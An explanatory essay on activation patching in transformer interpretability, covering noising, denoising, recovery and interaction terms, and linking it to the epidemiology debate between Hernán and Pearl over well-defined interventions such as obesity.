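# What Makes an Activation Patching Experiment Well Defined and Informative

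## How activation patching works

Activation patching is an experimental technique for finding out how a neural network produces its output. A researcher runs the network on one input, copies part of its internal state, inserts the copy into a run on another input, and measures how the output changes. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings. An *activation* is a number, or a vector (an ordered list of numbers), that the network computes while turning its input into an output. The *site* is the place in the network where the researcher replaces the activation.

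Early uses of activation patching on language models date from around 2020 and include a study of gender bias by Jesse Vig and colleagues. Researchers have never settled on one name for the method. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as names for roughly the same operation.

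### The parts of a transformer

Most of these experiments use transformer language models. Such a model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token that could come next. To turn the logits into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. A token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is therefore about twenty times as probable.

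As the model computes logits from text, it keeps one vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, the *residual stream*, as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token alone. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the last position into logits for the next token.

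Each layer has a set of *attention heads* and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The heads work in parallel and move information between positions. At each position, a head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one, takes a weighted mix of information from their streams, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use widely, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total.

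Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so one head's contribution travels alongside everything else in the stream. Information can almost always bypass any single head, and patching one head leaves the other routes carrying information from the original input.

### The protocol

A patching experiment needs two inputs. The *clean input* shows the behaviour under study and the *counterfactual input* is an altered version of it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in", where the right continuation is "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", where it is "Rome". One of the two supplies the activation (the *donor run*) and the other receives it (the *recipient run*). The steps are these:

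1. Run the model on the donor input and store its activations.
2. Run the model on the recipient input without any change and record the output.
3. Run the model on the recipient input again. When the computation reaches the chosen site, overwrite the activation there with the stored one.
4. Let the model finish the run, and compare the output with the outputs of the two ordinary runs.
5. Repeat for other sites and for many pairs of inputs.

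In the third run, everything upstream of the site keeps its value from the recipient run. Everything downstream is computed from the donor input's activation at the site and the recipient input's other activations. The site may be the whole residual stream at one layer and position, the output of one head, a single neuron, or a subspace (a chosen set of directions within a vector). Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large sites and then narrowing down.

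### Noising, denoising and ablation

Patching can go in either direction. *Denoising* inserts clean activations into the counterfactual run to see whether the clean behaviour returns. *Noising* inserts counterfactual activations into the clean run to see whether that behaviour is impaired. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether the activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether they are necessary to maintain it.

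They argue that noising and denoising are not mirror images, using an invented *circuit* (a subset of components and connections proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour). A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present. The counterfactual inputs are random words. Noising the head, the neuron, or the embedding of either word breaks the completion. In denoising, restoring the head alone has no effect because "Peace" is still absent, but restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back. The neuron's clean activation already contains the result of the earlier clean computation, so a strong denoising effect at a late site may reflect computation that happened much earlier.

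*Ablation* means replacing an activation to remove the information in it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual kinds. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over some set of inputs, and noise ablation adds random numbers to it. Resampling ablation replaces it with its value on another input, typically one chosen at random. Noising with a hand-picked counterfactual input is similar to resampling ablation, and some authors use one name for both. The choice of replacement can change which components look important.

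### A worked example

In a much-studied task, the model must name the person who receives an object. The clean input is "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The counterfactual input, "When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave a book to", changes the giver, so the right continuation becomes "John".

The outcome is the *logit difference*, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is unaffected by components that raise both logits equally, such as one that detects that a name should come next. The logit difference is also close to a linear function of the residual stream. Since heads add vectors to that stream, each head's contribution roughly adds to or subtracts from the logit difference.

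Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean input and −3 on the counterfactual input. The experimenter denoises one head: the model runs on the counterfactual sentence, but that head's output comes from the clean run. The logit difference is now 1. (All of these figures are illustrative.) The *recovery* is the share of the gap that the patch has closed:

recovery = (patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual) = (1 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4/6 ≈ 0.67

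A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. Values outside that range can occur. Before the patch, the model gave "John" about twenty times the probability of "Mary", and after the patch it gives "Mary" a little under three times the probability of "John".

The same formula can mislead when a patch only disrupts the computation. If the disruption leaves the model with no preference between the two names, the logit difference is 0 and the recovery is (0 − (−3)) / 6 = 0.5, which looks like partial success. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the score of each answer separately. If the score for "John" has fallen but the score for "Mary" has not risen, the head may not have carried the name.

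Zhang and Nanda ran this experiment on GPT-2 small, patching one head at a time and averaging the effects over 500 sentences. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect. Kevin Wang and colleagues had previously identified three "name mover" heads, which attend to the recipient's name from the last position and copy it to the output. With the name swap described above and the logit difference as the metric, the sweep detected one of the three, so a single sweep can miss even heads that act directly on the answer.

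A compact notation helps from here on. Let x be the clean input and x' the counterfactual input. Write M(x) for the activation at the site when the model runs on x, and Y(x) for the output, here the logit difference. Then Y(x, M(x')) is the output on input x with the site set to the value it takes on x'. That is noising. Denoising is the reverse, Y(x', M(x)). Adding an invented noising result to the figures above gives four runs:

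| Run | Notation | Logit difference (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Y(x) | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Y(x') | −3 |
| Denoising | Y(x', M(x)) | 1 |
| Noising | Y(x, M(x')) | 2 |

Denoising moves the output by 1 − (−3) = 4. Noising the same head moves it by only 3 − 2 = 1. Nothing has gone wrong in either run. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two procedures estimate different quantities, and that the gap between them is an interaction term:

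interaction = Y(x) − Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x, M(x')) + Y(x')

With the numbers in the table, the term is 3 − 1 − 2 − 3 = −3, which equals the noising effect minus the denoising effect. It measures how much the head's influence depends on the rest of the model. Here the head has a large effect when the rest of the model runs on the counterfactual sentence and a small effect when it runs on the clean one.

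The choice between noising and denoising matters much more in some experiments than in others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by their effect under each method and compared the two rankings. On a grammar task where the two inputs differ by one word, singular against plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. On the task of naming the recipient, it was 0.919 when the counterfactual input swapped the names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, with a counterfactual input that differed more from the clean one, it fell to 0.15, which means the two rankings were nearly unrelated.

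### The causal vocabulary

Statisticians usually describe quantities like Y(x, M(x')) in the *potential outcomes* framework, where each unit of study has one outcome for every treatment it might receive. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) gives the example of a job-training programme. Each person has an employment outcome with the programme, Y(1), and one without it, Y(0), and the causal effect for that person is the difference. But each person either enrols or does not, so one of the two outcomes is never observed. Researchers therefore rely on averages over groups and on assumptions such as consistency, which links the outcome they observe to the potential outcome they want to know.

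A patched run corresponds to a *nested* potential outcome, in which the unit receives one treatment while an intermediate variable, the mediator, takes the value it would have had under the other. In the notation of Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a drug trial's nested outcome would be Y(1, M₀), the patient's outcome with the drug but with some bodily quantity held at the value it would have had without the drug. Nobody can observe this outcome. Judea Pearl noted in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) that data cannot in general determine an average effect of this kind without extra assumptions.

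Neural networks don't have this obstacle. A network has no memory of a previous run unless someone supplies it, so the experimenter can run the same network on both inputs, store M(x'), and insert it while the network runs on x. The experimenter can then observe the outcome that would be unobservable in medicine. This is a major advantage, and it partly explains why people report patching results so confidently.

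The other standard tool is the *structural causal model*, a set of variables with one equation for each variable that depends on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates it with a gas grill. The gas level depends on the connection and the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether there is meat on the grill. *Intervening* on the flame means replacing its equation with "flame = low" and leaving every other equation unchanged. If the knob is set to high, the meat comes out rare after the intervention, but the gas level is still high because changes run only from causes to effects.

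Pearl's *do-operator* marks this difference between setting a value and seeing it. A low flame is evidence that the gas is low if a cook only sees it, but it is no evidence about the gas if the cook has set the flame low by other means, written do(flame = low).

A transformer fits this scheme unusually well because its code and weights supply every equation. A patch replaces one of these equations with a constant. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) defines the operation as fixing some variables at the values they would have under a different input and solving the remaining equations as before. In do-notation, Y(x, M(x')) is the output on input x under do(M = M(x')).

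### Well defined and informative

Activation patching always returns a number, because the later layers will compute logits from any vector of the right length inserted at the patched site, even one that no ordinary input would produce. Getting a number therefore doesn't guarantee that the experiment answers the causal question the researcher meant to ask.

Descriptions of activation patching can overstate what a result shows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that patching "allows researchers to make definitive causal claims" and can verify whether a component is responsible for a reasoning task. The causal claim is defensible in a narrow sense, because the patch did cause the change in the output and no hidden third factor can account for it. Saying that a component is responsible for a task is a much larger claim. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts,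 gives a simpler rule. If the output shifts towards the donor's behaviour, the activation was sufficient in that context, and if the output stays the same, the relevant information was elsewhere. The second part of the rule is too strong, since another component may hold the same information or compensate for the change.

Two requirements help to sort such claims. An experiment is *well defined* if its result answers one specific question. "How important is this head?" is not specific enough, because both 4 and 1 in the table above could be the answer. Technical terms may not remove the ambiguity. As Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for the quantity that denoising gives, while a later convention uses it for the one that noising gives. "What would happen if the head did not carry the recipient's name?" is also ambiguous, because replacing the head's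 activation with zeros, an average or an activation from a sentence about other people would remove the name in each case, but the outputs may differ. A question that specifies the inputs, the site, the replacement value and the outcome measure has a single answer, though it may no longer be the question the researchers wanted to answer.

An experiment is *informative* if its result could differ depending on which account of the mechanism is true. A well-defined experiment can still be uninformative. For example, suppose we patch the entire residual stream at the last position, after the final layer, from the clean run into the counterfactual run. The recovery is exactly 1 in any transformer, because the logits for the next token depend only on that activation.

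Geiger and colleagues remark that, in an obvious sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. They still lack a human-understandable description of the algorithm that the model's arithmetic carries out, and several competing descriptions can fit the same evidence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which more than one circuit reproduced the same behaviour, and more than one algorithm matched the same network under causal tests. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the related point that classifying a question as causal does not ensure that the evidence determines a unique answer.

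The sentence about John and Mary shows how an informative experiment differs from an uninformative one. Suppose denoising a head gives a high recovery. The head might pass on the recipient's name, "Mary", or it might pass on a position, "the second person mentioned", which a later component uses to look up the name. In the clean sentence, Mary is both the recipient and the second person mentioned, so either signal would lead to "Mary" when patched into "When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave a book to". The high recovery therefore doesn't support one explanation over the other. A donor activation from "When Mary and John went to the office, John gave a book to" can distinguish them, because the recipient is still Mary but she is now mentioned first. If the head carries a name, patching should again move the output towards "Mary". If it carries a position, the signal is now "the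 first person mentioned", which is John in the receiving sentence, so the output should remain "John".

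## The dispute in epidemiology over well-defined interventions

A causal question can specify what value a variable should take without specifying how it comes to take that value. Epidemiologists have disagreed for about two decades over whether such a question has an answer, and their usual example is obesity.

The dispute grew out of attempts to count the deaths that obesity causes. In the mid-2000s researchers published conflicting estimates of the *population attributable fraction*, here the share of deaths that would not occur if nobody were obese. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argued that the main weakness of such estimates was that they did not specify which interventions would bring about the reduction in deaths, and that better data and statistical models could not fix this.

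### Hernán and Taubman's argument

Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, turned this complaint into a general argument about causal inference. They measure obesity by body mass index (BMI), a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Jones (2024) describes the article's opening thought experiment in *Paper 1*, a set of reading notes. Investigators run three randomised trials, comparing people's usual behaviour with a compulsory exercise programme in the first, a diet in the second and both together in the third. In every trial the treated group has a lower BMI and a lower death rate, but the death rates differ between the trials. A government could use the results to choose the programme that saves the most lives, but it would not have learned "the effect of obesity".

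An observational study then compares the death rates of people above and below a BMI of 30, adjusts for other risk factors and reports one effect of obesity. It would be strange if this study could answer a question that three randomised trials could not. Hernán and Taubman's explanation is that its single figure refers to an intervention nobody has described. Their argument runs roughly like this:

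1. A causal effect is a difference between outcomes under specified interventions.
2. People can reach the same BMI in different ways, such as exercise, diet or surgery.
3. Those ways can lead to different outcomes, even for the same person at the same BMI.
4. A person therefore has no single outcome "at a BMI of 25", only one for each way of getting there.
5. So "the effect of obesity on mortality" names no single quantity until someone specifies the intervention.

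Their critics mostly accept that diet and exercise can have different effects at the same BMI, but they reject the opening premise that a causal effect has to be the effect of a specified intervention.

Hernán and Robins (2024), in the textbook *Causal Inference: What If*, give an example in which the effect of gaining weight depends on how a man gains it. Zeus gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. In one universe he gains them by exercising less and has a fatal heart attack at 49, while in an otherwise identical universe he gains them by eating more and has no fatal heart attack before 50.

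### Consistency and versions of treatment

The condition that fails in Zeus's case is *consistency*. Let A be the treatment a person received and Y the outcome that followed. Let Y^a, another way of writing Y(a), be the person's potential outcome under treatment a. The condition is:

if A = a, then Y^a = Y

Without consistency, we cannot use the death rate among people who already have a BMI of 25 to predict what would happen if someone lowered other people's BMI to 25.

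Hernán and Robins consider consistency less trivial than it seems when we say that a man who took aspirin and died has death as his outcome under aspirin. Consistency has two parts: the description of a must be exact enough for Y^a to have one value, and the treatment in the data must match that description. A study can meet the first requirement and fail the second if it defines a treatment well but nobody in the data received it. For example, investigators might define "heart transplant" as an operation by a surgeon who has performed at least ten in the past five years, and then find that every surgeon in their data has performed between five and nine.

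When a treatment comes in several *versions*, the condition needs a second index, k, for the version:

if A = a and the version is k, then Y^(a,k) = Y

Researchers can drop the k and go back to Y^a if every version of the treatment would give the person the same outcome. Epidemiologists call this condition *treatment variation irrelevance*. It might hold for the transplants if surgeons learn nothing relevant after their fifth operation, but it would be hard to defend if every surgeon in the data had performed only one operation.

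An invented example shows what happens when it fails. Everyone in a population starts with a BMI of 35, and 12% of those who stay there die within ten years. Diet and surgery both bring BMI down to 25, but 8% of people die after the diet and 11% after surgery. The dieters, the surgical patients and those who did neither were equally healthy at the start, so confounding plays no part. A researcher who records only BMI compares the people at 25 with the people at 35:

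| Share who reached 25 by diet | Deaths at BMI 25 | Reduction from 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 4 points |
| 75% | 8.75% | 3.25 points |
| 20% | 10.4% | 1.6 points |
| 0% | 11% | 1 point |

If p is the share who dieted, the reduction is 1 + 3p percentage points. None of these estimates is biased, and larger samples would not bring them closer together. Each is correct for a policy that sends people to diet and surgery in those proportions. A health service that read the 3.25-point estimate and paid only for surgery would get a reduction of 1 point.

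Randomisation alone does not solve the problem. Hernán and Robins imagine two trials of the same operation, run under the same protocol in identical populations. The protocol describes the operation but doesn't say how to match patients with surgeons. In one trial, the experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies. In the other, patients go to surgeons without regard to risk or experience, and many high-risk patients die.

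A vague intervention also makes confounding harder to deal with. Researchers try to adjust for factors that influence both the treatment and the outcome, but those factors are difficult to list when nobody has specified the treatment. Jones notes that adjusting for many factors also leaves some subgroups with very few people to compare, which threatens positivity.

### How specific an intervention has to be

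The demand for detail has no obvious end. A diet can cut fat or sugar, quickly or slowly, with or without professional support. Hernán addressed this problem in *Does Water Kill?* (2016). The title question is too vague to answer, and so is asking whether a swig of fresh water kills. Specifying that the swig comes from the Broad Street pump, which spread cholera in London in 1854, brings the question much closer to having an answer. Hernán advises adding detail until no *meaningful* vagueness remains, which is less demanding than removing all vagueness.

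Hernán and Robins illustrate this standard with exercise. An investigator who studies running should specify its duration, frequency and intensity, but can ignore whether people run round the park clockwise or anticlockwise, since experts agree that the direction makes no difference. Hernán and Robins say that investigators don't know whether they have specified enough, because experts rely on current knowledge and later research could prove them wrong, for instance by showing that leaning to the right while running is harmful. Their textbook cites Hernán's article and a 2016 commentary by Robins and Weissman for a longer discussion of both parts of consistency.

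An intervention can be sufficiently well defined even if nobody can carry it out. Hernán and Robins point out that scientists regarded the effects of genetic variants on disease as well defined before anyone could modify a gene.

How specific a treatment must be also depends on the outcome. If employers see applicants' photographs when deciding whom to interview, the relevant treatment is obesity as the employer perceives it, and how an applicant became obese may not matter. Obesity can therefore be specific enough for a study of job discrimination but too vague for a study of heart attacks.

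### Pearl's manipulation-neutral effect

Judea Pearl rejects the idea that a state's effect depends on how the state is produced. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?* (2018), he argues that Hernán and Taubman confuse a state with the interventions people use to reach it. Pearl defines do(obesity = x) as the smallest change that makes obesity equal to x. The processes that respond to obesity then respond as usual, and everything else stays intact. Diet and exercise are not part of the definition. A researcher who cares about the means can define another operator, do_a(x), where a is the means used, but Pearl regards it as a different quantity from the manipulation-neutral do(x).

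No doctor can perform such an operation on obesity. Pearl assigns it to "Lady Nature", who might raise the fat content of a certain muscle by 1% without altering anything people have to change to gain or lose weight.

In a structural causal model, consistency is a theorem. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x. If X already equals x for a person, the replacement changes nothing, so the outcome under the intervention must equal the actual outcome. Pearl (2010), in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, defends this result even for treatments whose versions have different side effects. David Lewis's account of counterfactuals gives the same result, because it evaluates "if A had been a" in the possible world closest to ours, which is our own world when A is in fact a.

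Hernán and Robins accept that consistency always holds under Lewis's definition, but object that the closest world remains vague for everyone who did *not* receive a. Pearl's theorem has a similar limit, because it guarantees consistency within a model but not that the model describes people correctly. A model of the example above in which BMI alone determines deaths would satisfy the theorem but wrongly predict the same death rate after diet and after surgery. A better model needs separate arrows from diet and surgery to death, and Pearl agrees that a model must encode the characteristics of an intervention before it can predict the intervention's effects. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* (Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt, 2017) adds that Pearl's models build in the assumption of consistency for interventions on every variable in the diagram, whereas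 other approaches assume it only for the exposure under study.

Suppose, then, that the better model is right and that the effects simply add up. Let b be the change in deaths due to BMI itself, in percentage points, and let d and s be the changes due to the side effects of diet and surgery. The data give two equations:

b + d = −4

b + s = −1

The two equations don't determine the three unknowns. If b is −2, the diet has further benefits worth 2 points and surgery has harms worth 1. If b is −3, the diet's further benefits are worth 1 point and surgery's harms 2. If b is 0, BMI has no effect and the side effects account for everything. The effect of do(BMI = 25) has a definite value in each model, but we can't tell from these data which model is right. Pearl would call this an estimation problem. Researchers don't normally call an effect undefined just because they haven't measured everything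 that influences its cause.

### What a manipulation-neutral effect is good for

Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, argues that the value of do(x) is useful even when nobody can set x directly, because it constrains the effects of interventions people can carry out. In the simplest case, a diet I affects life expectancy Y only by changing cholesterol X. If one unit of I changes X by a, and one unit of X changes Y by b, the effect of the diet is a × b. With suitable scaling, b is the most that any such diet could achieve, so if b is close to zero, there is little point in looking for better ways to lower cholesterol. An estimate of b from a study of one diet also helps predict the effect of another.

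The same reasoning works without straight-line relationships:

E(Y | do(I)) = Σ P(x | do(I)) × E(Y | do(x)), summed over all values x

The average outcome under the diet is the average of the outcomes at each cholesterol level, weighted by how often the diet produces that level.

Pearl also argues that claims about do(x) can be tested indirectly. Under certain assumptions, a model that includes cholesterol can predict the effect of a diet from observational data. A randomised trial of the diet can then measure that effect directly, and if the result differs from the prediction, the model is wrong. Pearl compares this with the discovery of Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

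These results depend on the diet having no other way to affect the outcome, and Hernán and Taubman doubt that this holds for diet and exercise. In the version of the example where b is 0, the diet still prevents four deaths per hundred people. Pearl allows for such cases. He holds that do(x) limits only the part of an intervention's effect that runs through X, and that any excess must come from side effects. His illustrations sometimes omit this qualification. In the 2018 article, a buyer who knows that obesity is harmless turns away a salesman offering a drug that reduces it, but the buyer is right only if the drug has no other benefit.

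A better case for do(x) comes from Pearl's exchange with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who objected that real policies rarely resemble ideal interventions. Pearl replied that researchers still want to know the effect of smoking on cancer, even though no law or campaign available today can simply stop people smoking. That effect is a fairly stable biological fact, while the effect of banning cigarette advertisements varies with how people respond to advertising. Someone who knows the biological effect can use it to assess many different policies in many countries.

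### Gas pressure and blood pressure

Pearl's most intuitive argument uses the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, in which the pressure P of a gas depends on its volume V, its amount n and its temperature T (R is a constant). Nobody can change the pressure without changing at least one of the other three, and each of those changes has its own side effects. People still talk sensibly about the effect of tyre pressure on how bumpy a ride is.

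They can do so because bumpiness depends on how stiff the tyre is, and a given pressure makes the tyre about equally stiff whether a mechanic pumped in air or the road warmed the air already inside. Epidemiologists call this treatment variation irrelevance. Heating the air and adding more of it could have different effects on another outcome, such as the ageing of the rubber. Physicists could still separate the effects of pressure and temperature, because pressure is one precisely defined quantity and they know the relevant laws.

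The example therefore supports Pearl's claim that a manipulation-neutral effect can make sense, but it doesn't show that obesity has one, because people with a BMI of 25 can have quite different bodies. Daniel and colleagues ask whether people who hypothetically lose weight lose it from the waist, the hips or both, since current evidence suggests that the consequences would differ. Even Lady Nature, who changes weight without diet or surgery, has to choose where to remove the fat. Pearl concedes that BMI is a crude proxy and that a list of many factors would describe obesity better. His own example of a precise intervention, on the fat in one muscle, resembles the questions about changes in cells that Hernán and Robins predict scientists will one day ask instead of the question about obesity.

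Pearl argues, using blood pressure as a medical example, that if an effect is undefined whenever it depends on the means used, then blood pressure has no well-defined effect on any organ, and doctors have no clear reason to measure it. But Hernán and Taubman's argument applies only when the choice of means changes the outcome. Hernán and Robins say that investigators may be willing to assume that it doesn't matter which drug lowers a patient's blood pressure. Under that assumption, "the effect of lowering blood pressure with drugs" refers to one quantity.

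Trials can check an assumption of this kind. The review *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* (2023) quotes a proposal by Yanovski and colleagues to randomly assign people to several treatments that cause weight loss by different mechanisms. If health improved by a similar amount under all of them, the result would support attributing the improvement to the weight loss itself. Unequal improvements would leave it unclear whether the weight loss was responsible, as in the example of diet and surgery.

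### The pluralist criticism

Other critics thought the whole discipline risked becoming too narrow. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, used the term "restricted potential outcomes approach" for the view that epidemiologists should ask only about well-specified interventions, and in practice only about those humans can carry out. They recommended "pragmatic pluralism", which means using whichever concept of cause suits the problem.

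Their objection is partly about feasibility. Moving tectonic plates cause earthquakes and heat waves cause deaths, though nobody can intervene on either. Long before statins made high cholesterol treatable, researchers held that it caused heart disease. The critics argue that if high cholesterol was a cause then, mutations in BRCA1 and BRCA2 are causes now, whether or not medicine ever finds a way to change them.

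Epidemiologists have long studied *states*, such as obesity, high blood pressure or carrying a particular gene, as causes of disease. Vandenbroucke and colleagues warn that if interventions alone have well-defined effects, the discipline would have to give up this successful part of its work.

They think the demand for specificity raises a deeper problem. Hernán and Taubman treat an hour of strenuous exercise a day as a well-defined intervention, but running, cycling, rugby and boxing may have very different effects on mortality. Vandenbroucke and colleagues call this a double standard. The demand for specificity could also lead to a regress. To know whether "running" is well specified, researchers must first know whether sprinting and middle-distance running have the same effect, and before that whether 100-metre and 200-metre sprints do. In other cases the detail seems unnecessary. Blood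 pressure drugs work by several mechanisms, but lowering blood pressure is broadly beneficial whichever drug a patient takes.

Hernán's standard of sufficient definition stops the regress, because experts can judge that sprint distance doesn't matter without first running a study. It is a weaker reply to the charge of a double standard, because if expert judgement can make "exercise" specific enough, it could in principle do the same for "obesity". The difference is then a matter of degree, and it rests on evidence that the ways of losing weight differ more in their effects on mortality than the ways of exercising do.

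The pluralists also worried about evidence. The statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested that some people have a constitution that inclines them both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Data on trends over time helped to refute this idea in the 1950s, because lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, too quickly for genetic change to explain. Such data are poor evidence of causation by themselves and are nothing like a trial of a specified intervention, but here they ruled out the main rival explanation.

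### The replies

VanderWeele, Hernán, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Robins replied in a letter that the critics had attacked a straw man, because their approach allows interventions that are not humanly feasible, as long as they are well defined. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in their *Authors' Reply*, welcomed the clarification but asked what "intervention" meant if it no longer meant something people could do. If an intervention is any surgical change to a variable such as exercise, they saw no reason to forbid a surgical change to obesity itself.

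According to Pearl, VanderWeele later proposed that a hypothetical intervention is well defined if the state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail a single outcome. VanderWeele's example is the temperature in a town on a particular day. For it to have been different, the wind, the air pressure and the temperature in neighbouring towns might also have had to be different, and the outcome could depend on which of these changed. Pearl's do-operator changes the temperature alone and holds all these other factors at their actual values. The two proposals differ over whether a hypothetical change must include everything that would naturally accompany it.

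Daniel and colleagues gave the most detailed defence of the formal approach. They agreed that an intervention need not be feasible. As an example, they cited a study by Bekaert and colleagues of how many intensive care deaths would have been avoided if no patient had caught an infection in hospital, even though no known measure could prevent all such infections.

They also distinguished claims that an effect exists, such as "obesity is a cause of death", from claims about its size, such as "obesity raises the risk of death by 20%". To interpret the 20%, a reader needs to know what change it refers to. They think philosophers mostly debate the first kind of claim, while epidemiologists mostly need the second. This distinction answers much of the pluralists' objection about states, because a state can be a cause even when nobody can attach a meaningful number to its effect. The effects of some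 states can also be quantified. It is fairly clear what it would mean for a person not to have inherited a BRCA1 mutation, with all other genes and the environment at conception unchanged, whereas imagining an obese person as lean requires imagining many other changes as well.

For cases like obesity, they rely on the idea of a *non-invasive* intervention, which sets everyone's exposure to x without changing the outcomes of people who already have x. In the example above, surgery for the whole population isn't non-invasive, because it would change the risks of people who had reached a BMI of 25 by diet. A weaker condition requires only that the average outcome among people who already have x stay the same. Suppose 75% of the people at 25 got there by diet, and a policy assigned everyone to diet or surgery at random in that proportion. Individual outcomes might change, but the average death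 rate would remain 8.75%. Daniel and colleagues credit Hernán and VanderWeele with showing that an observational estimate of the effect of obesity, if its other assumptions hold, describes the effect of a random mixture of this kind. They consider such an estimate relevant to scientific understanding but of limited value for immediate policy decisions.

They found the historical evidence less convincing. They argued that a few famous successes of informal reasoning prove little if nobody counts the failures, and that researchers in the formal tradition have also worked on time trends.

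### What remains disputed

Feasibility has largely dropped out of the debate, and the two sides have also moved closer on whether states can be causes. Broadbent and colleagues read the letter from VanderWeele and the others as conceding that states may be causes, and as setting them aside only because interventions are easier to study. They describe this as close to their own view, that states are causes but need broader methods. But they also quote Hernán and Taubman's earlier statement that causal effects "cannot be defined, much less computed" without well-defined interventions, a much stronger claim. Hernán's website still lists the effect of obesity on mortality among the questions that some researchers, himself included, do not consider good scientific ones.

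Pearl and Hernán agree that BMI is too crude a variable. They disagree over whether a full description of the body's state would be enough. Pearl thinks it would, since the body responds to its condition and not to its history. Hernán and Robins also want to know how the state would come about, because any real way of changing it may affect the outcome by other routes.

There is no agreed test of when an intervention is well defined. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* (2024), an article on how researchers define income, suggests that perhaps no exposure in epidemiology satisfies consistency in the strictest sense. It advises researchers to state which variations of an exposure their estimates combine.

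It is also unclear how much the dispute should change everyday research. *Educational note: types of causes* (2019), a short guide for epidemiologists, points out that long-term studies of obesity and exercise would follow people, record confounders and analyse the data in much the same way. The two studies differ when someone uses the results. A 2024 Belgian study, *The potential impact fraction of population weight reduction scenarios on non-communicable diseases*, estimated how much chronic disease lower BMIs would prevent, and acknowledged that its figures assume every way of lowering BMI has the same effect, which is unlikely. In *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose assessing how much a conclusion depends on the treatment having no hidden versions.

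## Changing an activation and changing a concept

A researcher cannot set a person's BMI without choosing how to do it. Activation patching avoids this problem if the researcher makes claims only about the activation, because the code sets every coordinate of the vector to exactly the intended value. The same problem arises when the researcher describes the patch as changing a concept, such as gender or grammatical number.

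### Computing effects that no trial can measure

Medical researchers often want to know how much of a treatment's effect runs through an intermediate variable. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl discusses a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. A trial that randomises both the drug and the aspirin can measure the drug's *controlled* direct effect, which is its effect when everyone takes the same dose of aspirin. The *natural* effects use the dose that each patient would have taken anyway. If x is no drug, x' is the drug and M is the aspirin dose, then:

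natural direct effect = Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x)

natural indirect effect = Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x)

For the direct effect, the patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would without it. For the indirect effect, the patient doesn't get the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would with it.

Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. If recovery counts as 1 and no recovery as 0, the drug's controlled direct effect with aspirin is 1. Its natural direct effect is 0, because the patient takes no aspirin without the drug. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the natural indirect effect is also 0, even though prescribing the drug cures the patient. The whole effect comes from the interaction between the drug and aspirin, and the same kind of interaction term makes the results of noising and denoising differ.

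Both formulas contain a nested outcome, which nobody can observe in a patient. Robins and Greenland (1992) showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each person receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Some critics regard claims about natural effects as unscientific because no experiment on the drug, the aspirin and the disease could refute them.

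Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, avoid the objection by adding variables to the causal model so that an experiment on the new variables would measure the natural direct effect. They warn that the experiment is sometimes far-fetched. In a network it is routine, because every patched run produces a nested outcome.

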